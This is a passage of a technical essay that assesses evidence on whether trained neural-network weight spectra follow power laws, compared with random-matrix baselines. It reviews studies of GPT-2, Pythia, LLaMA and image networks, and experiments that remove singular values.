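If a weight matrix stores thousands of overlapping associations, researchers can learn little about most of them from individual neurons. The matrix's singular values describe it as a whole and can be calculated from the weights alone. Several groups report that the singular values of trained networks follow a power law, as word frequencies and city sizes do.

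Most of the evidence supports only the claim that trained spectra are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that a trained matrix has more very large singular values than a random one. This is weaker than the claim that they follow a power law, because a spectrum can be heavy-tailed without following one.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Before training, a weight matrix usually contains independent random numbers. Suppose it has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries have mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, almost all its singular values lie between two edges:

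$$s_{\min}=\sigma\sqrt n\,\big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\big),\qquad s_{\max}=\sigma\sqrt n\,\big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

Between the edges, the density of singular values is

$$P(s)=\frac{n/m}{\pi\sigma^2 n\,s}\sqrt{(s_{\max}^2-s^2)(s^2-s_{\min}^2)} .$$

For a large m × n random matrix with m ≤ n and independent, zero-mean entries of standard deviation σ, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts the singular values between σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)). The MLP matrices in GPT-2 medium are 1,024 × 4,096 or the transpose, which has the same singular values. With σ = 0.02, the singular values of a random matrix this size fall from 1.92 at rank 1 to about 1.23 at rank 512 and 0.64 at rank 1,024.

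The law holds for any large matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and the same finite variance, even if they aren't normally distributed. So if a trained matrix has a very different spectrum, the cause is usually how its entries are arranged, not the shape of their histogram.

The singular values of a random square matrix have a lower edge of zero, and their density is a quarter circle that is highest at zero. With σ = 0.02, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has an upper edge of 1.28. Its singular value at rank 512 is still about 0.52, but about 100 singular values are below 0.1 and about ten are below 0.01. On a logarithmic axis from rank 1 to rank 1,024, the last 512 ranks take up only a tenth of the width, so the plot slopes gently and then drops steeply at the end. This drop is normal for a random square matrix, so it isn't evidence that training left some dimensions unused.

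### Power laws and their exponents

A spectrum follows a power law if the r-th largest singular value is

$$s_r = C\,r^{-\beta}$$

for some constant C and rank exponent β. Taking logarithms gives log s_r = log C − β log r, so a plot with two logarithmic axes shows a straight line with slope −β.

Many papers instead describe the density of the squared singular values λ = s², which in a power-law tail is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. To convert between the two exponents, count how many squared singular values exceed λ. This is the rank r at which $C^2r^{-2\beta}=\lambda$, so the count is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/(2\beta)}$. The density is the rate at which the count falls as λ rises, which is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/(2\beta)-1}$. The tail exponent is therefore

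$$\alpha = 1+\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

For example, singular values of 10, 7.07, 5.77 and 5 have β = 1/2, and their squares are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25. The number of squares at or above λ is 100/λ, rounded down, so the density falls as $\lambda^{-2}$ and α is 2.

| Rank exponent β | Tail exponent α | Ratio of the 1st to the 1,000th singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 32 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 5.6 |
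| 1/10 | 6 | 2 |

A smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 6, the singular values fall by only half over the first thousand ranks, less than they do in the random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix. A fitted exponent of 6 is therefore little evidence of a heavy tail.

### How to test for a power law

Many curves look straight on a logarithmic plot, especially over a short range. In a plot of 1,000 ranks, the first ten singular values take up a third of the width, although they are only 1% of the values. A proper test uses the values themselves, usually with the procedure that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009.

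The first step is to choose a cut-off, because a power law typically describes only the largest values. The procedure tries many cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. For the k values above a cut-off $\lambda_{\min}$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the exponent is

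$$\hat\alpha = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})} .$$

Suppose the squared singular values are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20, and the cut-off is 20. Dividing the first four values by 20 and taking natural logarithms gives 1.61, 0.92, 0.51 and 0.22, which add up to 3.26. The estimated exponent is therefore 1 + 4/3.26, or about 2.2, while the true exponent is 2. Extending the sequence and lowering the cut-off so that 100 values lie above it brings the estimate to 2.02.

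This formula gives an exponent for any list of numbers, including lists that don't follow a power law. To test whether the data follow one, we then generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each in the same way, and count how many fit worse than the real data. If fewer than, say, 5% do, we reject the power law.

Even if a power law passes this test, another distribution may fit equally well. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two fitted distributions. The exponential is the easiest alternative to rule out, but a better fit than the exponential is evidence only of a heavy tail. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve, is also heavy-tailed and bends only slowly on a logarithmic plot. A truncated power law has an extra factor that cuts off the largest values exponentially. The data favour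 a power law in particular only if it fits better than alternatives like these.

A Hill plot is another check, and it shows how the estimate $\hat\alpha$ changes as the cut-off moves. Each point comes from the Hill estimator, which is the formula for $\hat\alpha$ with the cut-off placed at a chosen rank. A true power law gives a plateau, because every part of its tail has the same exponent.

Another useful check is to shuffle the matrix's entries and recalculate its singular values. Shuffling keeps the entries' values but destroys their arrangement. If the heavy tail disappears, it came from the arrangement. If it survives, a few extreme entries are probably responsible.

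All these fits treat the singular values as independent draws, which they aren't. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, measured the gaps between neighbouring singular values in trained image classifiers, after rescaling them to an average gap of 1. The gaps matched the curve for random matrices,

$$P(g)=\frac{\pi g}{2}\,e^{-\pi g^2/4},$$

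which makes very small gaps rare. Under this curve, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with almost 10% for independent points. Evenly spaced values follow a smooth curve more closely than independent draws would, so the standard test probably accepts power laws too easily. Its rejections are more trustworthy than its acceptances.

### Conjecture's plots of GPT-2 and Pythia

The AI safety company Conjecture described the spectra of language models in three blog posts in 2023. One of them, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, plots the singular values of every block of GPT-2 medium against their rank on logarithmic axes. The curves look like power laws with a sharp drop at the last ranks. The post concludes that the spectra follow a power law and that the matrices use slightly fewer dimensions than they have.

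They judged the fit by eye and gave neither an exponent nor a goodness-of-fit test. Still, the singular values of a random matrix with the shape of GPT-2's MLP matrices would fall by a factor of only about 1.6 over the first 512 ranks, so a clearly sloping line is decent evidence that training changed the spectrum. The drop at the end is less informative because it would also appear in a random square matrix, such as an untrained attention output matrix. In a random MLP matrix, the smallest singular value would be a third of the largest, so a much deeper drop in a trained MLP matrix would also be evidence of training.

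Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* covers five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. EleutherAI saved their weights every 1,000 steps over a run of about 143,000. The MLP spectra had already changed from their random starting shape to something like a power law by the first of these checkpoints, and changed relatively little afterwards. The first block behaved differently from the rest. Conjecture attributed this to Pythia's design, in which the attention and MLP layers of each block run in parallel, so the first MLP layer reads the token embeddings directly.

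The attention output matrices, which write the results of attention to the residual stream, stayed close to random throughout training. In some blocks, the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values developed a few very large singular values and a heavier tail. These kept growing late in training, and the blocks where they appeared varied with model size. Overall, the final Pythia weights looked more random than those of GPT-2.

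Each training step used about 2 million tokens, so the MLP spectra took shape within the first 2 billion of 300 billion tokens, while the learning rate was still rising. Most of what the model learned later must therefore have left the overall shape of these spectra roughly unchanged. Conjecture also found that the tokens associated with the singular vectors resembled their final versions only very late in training.

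*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. The list of singular values quickly reached a cosine similarity close to 1 with its final version, while the weights were still far from their final values. This measure overstates early stability because singular values are never negative and are always listed in decreasing order. For example, a list of 1,024 equal singular values has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one that falls as $r^{-1/4}$. The spectra probably do settle before the weights, but the exponent could still be far from its final value when the similarity is 0.95.

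### Comparing trained matrices with sampled ones

Conjecture also found that the distribution of individual MLP weights moved from a normal distribution towards a logistic one, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The shift happened within the first few thousand training steps and seemed complete by step 20,000. A power law never fitted the individual weights particularly well.

Conjecture's *Addendum* fitted normal and logistic distributions to each trained matrix's entries, sampled new matrices of the same shape, and compared their singular values with those of the trained matrix. This control helps test whether the heavier tails in the histogram of entries explain the heavier tails in the spectrum. The two sampled matrices should have almost the same singular values, because a logistic distribution has finite variance, so a large matrix with independent logistic entries also follows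 the Marchenko-Pastur law. A mismatch with both sampled matrices therefore suggests that the trained entries aren't independent.

Conjecture found a better qualitative match in an untrained toy model that adds and multiplies random Gaussian matrices. In the largest Pythia model they studied, the matrices that write to the residual stream looked more random towards the end of the network, while those that read from it kept about the same shape or developed heavier tails.

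These comparisons are stronger evidence that trained weights differ from random matrices than that their spectra follow a power law. Conjecture repeated many of the plots with models trained on a version of the data that still contained duplicate documents, and the results looked almost identical by eye, so the patterns are probably not an accident of one training run. However, repeating the plots doesn't test which formula fits them.

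### The tail exponent as a measure of quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney had proposed a broader theory before these posts, called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They argue that training builds correlations into a network's weights, that these correlations give the spectra heavy tails, and that the tail exponent α shows how well each layer is trained. Their tool, WeightWatcher, estimates α without training or test data.

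According to the theory, well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6, with larger values indicating undertraining and smaller values indicating overfitting. *SETOL* (2025), which develops the theory further, adds that better models tend to have lower values within this range. Researchers have used α to choose learning rates for individual layers, decide when to stop training, and choose how many weights to remove from each layer.

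If the squared singular values have a density proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, their variance is already infinite at α = 3, and their mean becomes infinite at α = 2. SETOL calls α = 2 a critical value because the variance is infinite below it, but the variance does not explain why 2 is special. α = 2 corresponds to β = 1/2, and when β is larger, the sum of $r^{-2\beta}$ converges, so the first few singular values account for most of the sum of squares however large the matrix is.

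Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its α, which is an advantage over measures such as the largest singular value. Those measures change when one ReLU layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to compensate, even though the network's output stays the same. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) point out that such measures can therefore take almost any value in networks that compute the same function, and they test whether α does better.

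They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks reached about 97% accuracy, and the average α in each of the six layers was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. They then took one layer at a time and either reset its weights to their values before training or replaced them with new random ones. Resetting some middle layers hardly affected accuracy but often moved α far outside the range from 2 to 6. In other cases, new random weights ruined the network's accuracy while the layer's α stayed around 5.

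A defender of the theory could reply that a high α correctly describes a reset layer, because the layer is untrained even if the network still works. This accounts for the cases in which accuracy survived, but not for why a random layer can have a "good" exponent in a network that no longer works. Mason-Williams and colleagues also sampled 10,000 random initialisations of a 512 by 512 layer and found that a small but non-negligible share had an α between 2 and 6.

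A lower α doesn't always go with better performance during training either. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, trained small transformers to translate English into Chinese. In the largest model, the α of one attention matrix fell from 9.92 after the first pass through the data to 2.44 after 50 passes, then rose to 3.13 after 200. Over about the same period as that rise, the model's validation loss fell by another 4%.

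These results don't rule out a correlation between α and quality across many ordinary models, and such a correlation may still be useful in practice. But it wouldn't show that the spectra follow power laws, since any measure of how spread out the singular values are might predict quality about as well.

### Matrix shape changes the exponent

Even without training, α depends on a matrix's shape. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, the squared singular values of an elongated random matrix are closer together, relative to their size, than those of a square one, so the fitted tail is steeper and α is larger. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes well-trained elongated layers look undertrained. One example is the 512-by-100 last layer of an image classifier.

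If we apply the Hill estimator to the largest half of the singular values of a large, square random matrix, we get an α of about 2.1. For a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the same shape as those in GPT-2's MLP layers, we get about 3.5. Both values are in the supposedly good range, although neither matrix contains anything learned.

The exponent also depends on the cut-off. For a random matrix, the procedure by Clauset and colleagues often places the cut-off near the upper edge of the spectrum, where the density drops steeply, and this makes the exponent much larger. This is why most of the random layers that Mason-Williams and colleagues sampled had an α outside the range from 2 to 6. We can conclude little from an exponent unless we know the matrix's shape and how the cut-off was chosen.

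To remove the effect of shape, Hu and colleagues cut each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns. They pooled the squared singular values of the blocks and estimated α from the combined list. They used the corrected values to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed using SparseGPT, perplexity was 79, compared with 96 for uncorrected values. The correction seems to make α more useful for comparing layers, but this experiment doesn't test whether the tails are power laws.

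If a study finds a larger α in MLP layers than in attention layers, matrix shape alone could be the reason. In a standard GPT-2 block, the MLP matrices have a four-to-one aspect ratio, while the attention output matrix is square.

### Tests on image networks

Thamm and colleagues applied Hill plots and goodness-of-fit tests to image networks, including the large networks AlexNet and VGG19, which Martin and Mahoney had also studied. Most of each spectrum still looked random after training. In a small network with three hidden layers, the bulk followed a slightly adjusted Marchenko-Pastur curve with about the same parameters as before training, and a few larger singular values appeared above it.

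Of the published Hill plots for layers from four networks, three had no plateau. The fourth, from VGG19, had a flat stretch where the exponent α was about 2, but α rose to about 3 among the largest singular values, where a power law should hold best. A single exponent therefore doesn't describe that layer's tail.

They also ran the formal tests on eight layers and could not reject a power law in two of them: a convolutional layer in a small network and the last fully connected layer of AlexNet. Five layers failed the goodness-of-fit test. The eighth, in VGG19, narrowly passed with a p-value of 0.059, but a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

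The fitted exponents α in the eight layers ranged from 2.07 to 3.02. An analyst looking only at α would have classified all eight as well-trained layers with heavy tails, although a power law described six of them poorly. Thamm and colleagues accept that the tails are heavy but regard α only as a rough way to compare spectra.

How much the spectrum changes also depends on how a network is trained, and a network can learn quite a lot without developing a heavy tail. Thamm and colleagues rescaled one network's outputs and loss so that its weights barely moved during training. Its spectrum stayed almost exactly that of a random matrix, but the network still classified 50% of new images correctly, compared with 55% for the ordinary version and 10% for guessing.

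These results are strong evidence that power-law spectra are not a general property of trained networks. They are weaker evidence about transformers, which have a different architecture and train on much more varied data.

### Attention matrices

He and colleagues tested the query, key and value matrices of their translation models for power-law spectra. The models have up to 19 million parameters, and each matrix has only about 400 singular values. A power law fitted clearly better than an exponential in some matrices at some points in training, most consistently in the value matrix of the first layer. But a log-normal distribution often fitted better than a power law.

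He and colleagues nevertheless kept the power law, citing earlier work by Martin and colleagues. They also noted that tests can rarely distinguish the two distributions unless the data set is exceptionally large. This reasonably explains inconclusive results but doesn't justify preferring the power law. Their results support heavy tails in some attention matrices but don't settle whether those tails follow a power law.

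In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) estimated the upper Marchenko-Pastur edge of each attention matrix in 11 transformers and counted the singular values above it as outliers. The query matrices in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 1,519 outliers out of 4,096 singular values.

This number is much less surprising than it looks. To find the edge, Dewage and colleagues estimated the variance of the random part by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. For a random square matrix, this gives only about a third of the correct variance. The usual formula then puts the edge too low, so about 1,290 singular values of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues did not include this random baseline, so the table compares it with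 their counts for two models.

| Model and matrix | Shape | Outliers | Outliers if random | Share of squared sum | Share if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,393 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,535 | 1,290 | 90% | 72% |
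| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 140 | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 140 | 43% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,490 | 1,290 | 86% | 72% |

All these matrices have more outliers than random matrices of the same shape, so they seem to contain structure. But most of the outliers in the square matrices would be there without any training. One of Dewage and colleagues' main findings is that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models like LLaMA-3, where several attention heads share the same keys and values. Most of this difference arises because these matrices are also smaller and more elongated. About 21% of the singular values in LLaMA-3's value matrices count as outliers, compared with 13% in a random matrix of that shape. For its query matrices, the figures are 37% and 31%.

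In LLaMA-2, the query and key matrices differ more from random matrices than the output matrices do, as Conjecture also found in Pythia. But in LLaMA-3, the output matrices have almost as many outliers as the query matrices, so attention output weights probably don't stay random in all models.

Counting outliers can't show whether the tail is a power law, because a power law and a random bulk with many outliers can both put a lot of singular values above the edge. Dewage and colleagues call the division into signal and noise approximate and cite heavy tails as one reason. They recommend shuffled and randomly initialised weights as controls for the large individual entries they examined, and the same controls would have revealed the problem with the threshold.

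### Token embeddings and MLP layers

*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) shows that about 10 to 30 of the 768 singular values of the smallest GPT-2's token embedding matrix stand clearly above a smooth bulk. Once the columns are centred, the bulk almost exactly matches a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law, which allows the variance to differ between directions. That flexibility makes a close match easier to get, but the gap between the outliers and the bulk is visible without any fit, and a single power law would not produce it.

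Conjecture's plots are good evidence that the spectra of the MLP matrices in both GPT-2 and Pythia differ from those of random matrices. The evidence for a power law is weaker, because Conjecture judged the fit only by eye.

Mason-Williams and colleagues report that power laws typically fit the distribution of squared singular values poorly in several experiments. They conclude that this undermines the statistical basis for α. It is therefore fair to call the MLP spectra that researchers have plotted heavy-tailed, but a power law is at best an approximation over part of their range.

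## Which singular values carry information

Researchers who compare trained weights with random matrices usually want to locate the learned information within the matrix. A weight matrix starts out random, so they infer that training caused any departure from the prediction for a random matrix. Thamm and colleagues call randomness the "zero information hypothesis" in this kind of test.

It is fairly safe to infer that singular values far outside the Marchenko-Pastur range carry information, because a large random matrix almost never has them. The converse, that values within the range carry no information, is much more doubtful, and it would have to be true for anyone to safely delete the bulk of a spectrum as noise.

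Thamm and colleagues tested the singular vectors of image classifiers' weights as well as the singular values. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector follow a normal distribution. They tested every right singular vector in a trained 512 by 512 layer and could reject this distribution only for those with large singular values. They concluded that training had added a rule involving a few directions to weights that otherwise kept the randomness they started with.

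A vector that passes the test may not be noise, because a learned direction that involves many coordinates, each by a different amount, can also have normally distributed entries.

### Outliers at both ends

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the same approach to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They found singular values above the Marchenko-Pastur range, as expected, but also some below it in many MLP matrices. In Pythia, both $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ had outliers at both ends. In Llama, which has gated layers, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ had outliers below the range but $W_{out}$ didn't. The singular values of the attention output matrices mostly stayed within the range.

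The small outliers alone aren't convincing, because the researchers calculated the range from the variance of all the entries in the trained matrix, including the contribution of the large outliers. This overestimates the variance of the random bulk, which raises both edges of the range. If a few large outliers account for 30% of the sum of squared singular values in a matrix with GPT-2's four-to-one MLP shape, about 7% of the singular values in a purely random bulk would fall below the lower edge.

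The singular vectors provide better evidence. For each matrix, Staats and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs over many tokens. Its eigenvectors $f_j$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along that direction. They then compared each right singular vector $v_k$ with the eigenvector closest to it:

$$O_k=\max_j\,|v_k\cdot f_j| .$$

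In block 10 of BERT, the overlap for $W_{in}$ exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. For a random vector with the same 768 dimensions, the largest of 768 overlaps would be about 0.12. An overlap of 0.5 means that one eigenvector accounts for a quarter of the singular vector's squared length, compared with about 1.5% by chance. A misplaced lower edge can't produce the high overlaps, since the overlap doesn't depend on the edge.

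However, the measure takes the maximum over all the eigenvectors, so a high overlap doesn't show whether the inputs vary a lot or very little along the direction. We'd also expect some of the low overlap in the bulk even if the bulk were learned. Singular values there are close together, so a little noise mixes their singular vectors and could spread a learned direction over dozens of them.

In Pythia's saved checkpoints, block 10 showed no overlaps at the start of training. After 1,000 steps, the singular vectors with large singular values already overlapped with the input directions in every matrix. The attention output matrix later lost its overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. The singular vectors of $W_{out}$ with small singular values gained their overlap only late in training, and those of $W_{in}$ became much more aligned in the same period. Conjecture had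 found that the overall shape of the MLP spectra was largely in place after 1,000 steps, but these vectors were still changing long after that.

The pattern varies between blocks. In block 15 of Pythia, the singular vectors of $W_{out}$ with the smallest singular values showed no clear overlap at the end of training, but the singular vectors of the attention output matrix with the largest singular values did show one.

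### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues also tested which singular values Pythia needs. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, from largest to smallest. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as all the $W_{in}$ matrices, and measured Pythia's perplexity on text from books.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity a lot for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. But in $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing one of the middle groups.

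Part of the difference between attention and MLP matrices comes from their shape. In a random square matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for less than 0.1% of the sum of their squares, so removing it barely changes the matrix. In a random matrix with a four-to-one shape, the smallest tenth accounts for about 3%. But a middle tenth of that matrix's singular values accounts for about 9%, so shape can't explain why removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a middle one.

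Staats and colleagues' explanation also depends on the matrix's shape. Unlike a square matrix, an elongated one starts with no singular values near zero, so training can reduce the weight of a particular direction by lowering its singular value.

If that is right, setting small singular values to zero is a poor test of what they do. Lowering a singular value makes the layer less sensitive to a direction, and setting it to zero reduces that sensitivity further instead of restoring it. If training had already lowered a value almost to zero, removing it would have no effect, even if the layer would work badly without the reduction. A better test would raise the small singular values to a typical level for the bulk and measure how much worse the layer works.

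### Why the size of the input matters

The effect of a singular value on the output also depends on how large the inputs are along its direction. The r-th term of the decomposition contributes $s_r\,(v_r\cdot x)\,u_r$ to Wx. Its average squared length is

$$s_r^2\;v_r^T C\,v_r, \qquad C = \text{the average of } xx^T \text{ over the inputs.}$$

Suppose a matrix W has singular values of 3 and 0.5. If inputs x typically have a component of size 1 along the first right singular vector and 20 along the second, the two terms contribute vectors of length 3 and 10 to the output Wx. Removing the smaller singular value would therefore change Wx more than three times as much as removing the larger one. If training had lowered the smaller value from 3 to 0.5, it would have reduced that term's contribution from 60 to 10.

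Inputs this uneven are plausible in a transformer, since some coordinates of the residual stream have extreme values. The argument also gives a better way to compress W. Keeping the largest singular values of W minimises the squared error in W itself. To minimise the average squared error in Wx, we compute the singular value decomposition of $WC^{1/2}$, keep its largest terms and multiply the result by $C^{-1/2}$. In the example, if the two components are uncorrelated, $WC^{1/2}$ has singular values of 10 and 3, so the order is reversed.

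Several compression methods measure the error this way, on a small sample of inputs. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) points out that even these methods mostly evaluate one matrix at a time, and don't directly measure how the error spreads through later layers and changes the model's final loss. A small change in Wx can matter much more than a large one that nothing later uses.

For a small change, calculus gives the effect on the loss. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, removing the r-th term changes the loss by approximately

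$$-\,s_r\;u_r^T G\,v_r .$$

A component can help or hurt a model's performance on a given task, so removing it can improve the model on that task even if the component contains something the model learned.

### LASER and the effect of fine-tuning

Improvements from removing small singular values have been controversial since Sharma, Ash and Misra published *The Truth Is in There* in 2023. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), sets the smaller singular values of chosen weight matrices to zero after training. Applying it to some MLP matrices improved accuracy on reasoning tasks without further training. However, Hsu and colleagues had found in 2022 that small singular values were essential for good performance.

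Staats and colleagues suggest that both results are right because Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their model before removing singular values, while Sharma and colleagues removed them without additional fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues tested this by training BERT to answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset and removing a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings.

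Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the normal variation between five training runs, but removing it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the largest tenth brought accuracy close to guessing in both cases. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

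Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. Their experiment doesn't show this, because a model that lost its small components before fine-tuning could learn to compensate for the damage, while a model that lost them afterwards couldn't. Removing them afterwards would therefore probably do more harm even if fine-tuning had put nothing in them. A fairer comparison would give both models the same amount of training after the removal.

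In the paper's own tests, removing the smallest tenth of Pythia's MLP singular values noticeably raised perplexity, even though the model hadn't been fine-tuned. This result also doesn't fit the idea that small singular values matter only after fine-tuning.

Two other studies count against the explanation, although neither settles the question:

- *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning mostly amplifies the largest singular values and leaves the rest largely intact. It could still rotate the small singular vectors without changing their singular values.
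- *Shortcuts in the Tail* decomposed the change in the weights during fine-tuning, instead of the weights themselves. Removing the small components of this change cost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy in three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also made the models rely less on misleading cues, by up to a factor of five on one benchmark. But the small components of the change may overlap with large components of the final matrix.

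The explanation would also explain only why LASER does little harm, not why it helps. Staats and colleagues propose that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, can worsen its reasoning, and that cutting the small singular values removes some of this training. They warn that compressing an aligned model could therefore undo its alignment. This is worth checking before deploying a compressed model, but they tested the idea only on BERT and BoolQ, which involve no alignment training. Their proposal also can't explain an improvement in a model that never had such training.

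The formula for the change in loss suggests a simpler explanation. Training makes the average gradient over the training data small, but the gradient for one task can still be large. When it is, some cuts will lower the loss on that task and others will raise it. A method that tries cuts in many layers and keeps the best will tend to find one that lowers it. LASER's results therefore don't rule out that the small components hold useful information for other inputs.

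### A student that copies a random teacher

The converse of the random-matrix inference fails even in a very simple case, which Thamm and colleagues acknowledged but did not test. A "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network that has the same design and fixed random weights. If the student succeeds perfectly by recovering the teacher's weights, its learned weight matrices have the same singular values as the teacher's random ones.

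The student has now learned everything it can, but its weights are random numbers, and its singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law as closely as they did before training. This is also true if the student has the same neurons in a different order, because reordering rows or columns doesn't change the singular values. A student with a single 512 by 512 matrix would have learned 262,144 independent numbers, but neither the matrix's singular values nor the entries of its singular vectors would show any sign of this.

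Thamm and colleagues reply that the method's success depends on the data. They think it works for image classification because the rule that separates the classes involves only a few directions. This is plausible when there are ten classes, but less convincing for a language model, which has to learn many facts that don't follow from any common rule.

### The spectrum of a full associative memory

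Arbitrary facts resemble the random pairs in the associative memory described earlier, where a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix reliably recalled 10,000 pairs. Each entry of that matrix is a sum of 10,000 small random products, one from each pair, so by the central limit theorem the entries are almost normally distributed. Different entries are also uncorrelated. When the number of pairs N is much larger than the dimension d, a matrix built this way is hard to distinguish from one filled with independent random numbers.

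The memory's spectrum is therefore close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. For random unit vectors, the law's upper edge is $2\sqrt{N/d}$, and the memory's largest singular value is higher by a fraction of roughly $d/(2N)$. With 10,000 pairs and $d = 1{,}000$, the edge is at 6.3 and the largest singular value is about 6.6. Only about 1% of the singular values lie above the edge.

The match improves for larger memories, because the number of pairs they can recall grows faster than their width. A memory with d = 10,000 can hold about 900,000 pairs by the capacity formula given earlier. At that load, its largest singular value would exceed the edge by only about 0.6%. Almost all of its spectrum would look random, even though it could still recall every pair.

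We can also calculate which singular values hold the pairs. Let $a_r$ and $b_r$ be the left and right singular vectors, so that $v_i$ can still stand for a stored value. When we look up $k_i$, the r-th term adds $s_r(a_r\cdot v_i)(b_r\cdot k_i)$ to the correct value's score. Averaged over all N pairs, this is

$$\frac{s_r}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_r\cdot v_i)(b_r\cdot k_i)=\frac{s_r}{N}\,a_r^TWb_r=\frac{s_r^2}{N}.$$

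Each term therefore contributes to the average correct score in proportion to its squared singular value. If we treat the spectrum as that of a random square matrix, the largest tenth of the singular values provides about 31% of that score, and the smallest half provides about 11%. Every part of the spectrum carries information, and no part is reserved for particular pairs. Removing the largest tenth would lower both the correct scores and the interference, and nearly every lookup would still succeed.

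If an MLP matrix held only random pairs, removing the smallest tenth of its singular values should have the least effect. In Pythia, removing the smallest tenth had more effect than removing some of the middle groups, which suggests that the smallest singular values of its MLP matrices hold something other than a random share of stored facts.

### Removing the bulk from attention matrices

Dewage and colleagues directly tested whether the bulk is only noise by removing singular values from all four types of attention matrix in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one model they removed all the outliers, and in others randomly chosen singular values from the bulk. The HellaSwag benchmark tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Random guessing gives a score of about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on PIQA.

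| Model | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 outliers | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 from the bulk | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 from the bulk of the value matrices | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

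Mistral-7B's collapse isn't surprising, because Dewage and colleagues removed more than a third of the singular values in its query matrices, which made up 87.5% of the sum of squares. They removed this many because their threshold classifies almost a third of the singular values of a random square matrix as outliers. They also removed outliers and bulk values from different models, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

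In the experiment on the bulk, LLaMA-1 lost only 0.7 points on HellaSwag but 6 on MMLU, more than half of its margin over guessing on that test. Dewage and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge depend on information spread widely across the spectrum, including the part that looks random. We'd expect this if the model stores many arbitrary facts the way an associative memory does, although the experiment concerned attention matrices, not MLP layers.

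LLaMA-3's value matrices are the clearest counterexample to the idea that the bulk is noise. Removing about a quarter of their bulk singular values reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. PIQA fell by only 3.3 points, so the model may have lost something specific to MMLU, such as the ability to pick an answer by its letter, rather than knowledge in general.

### Random weights that a network needs

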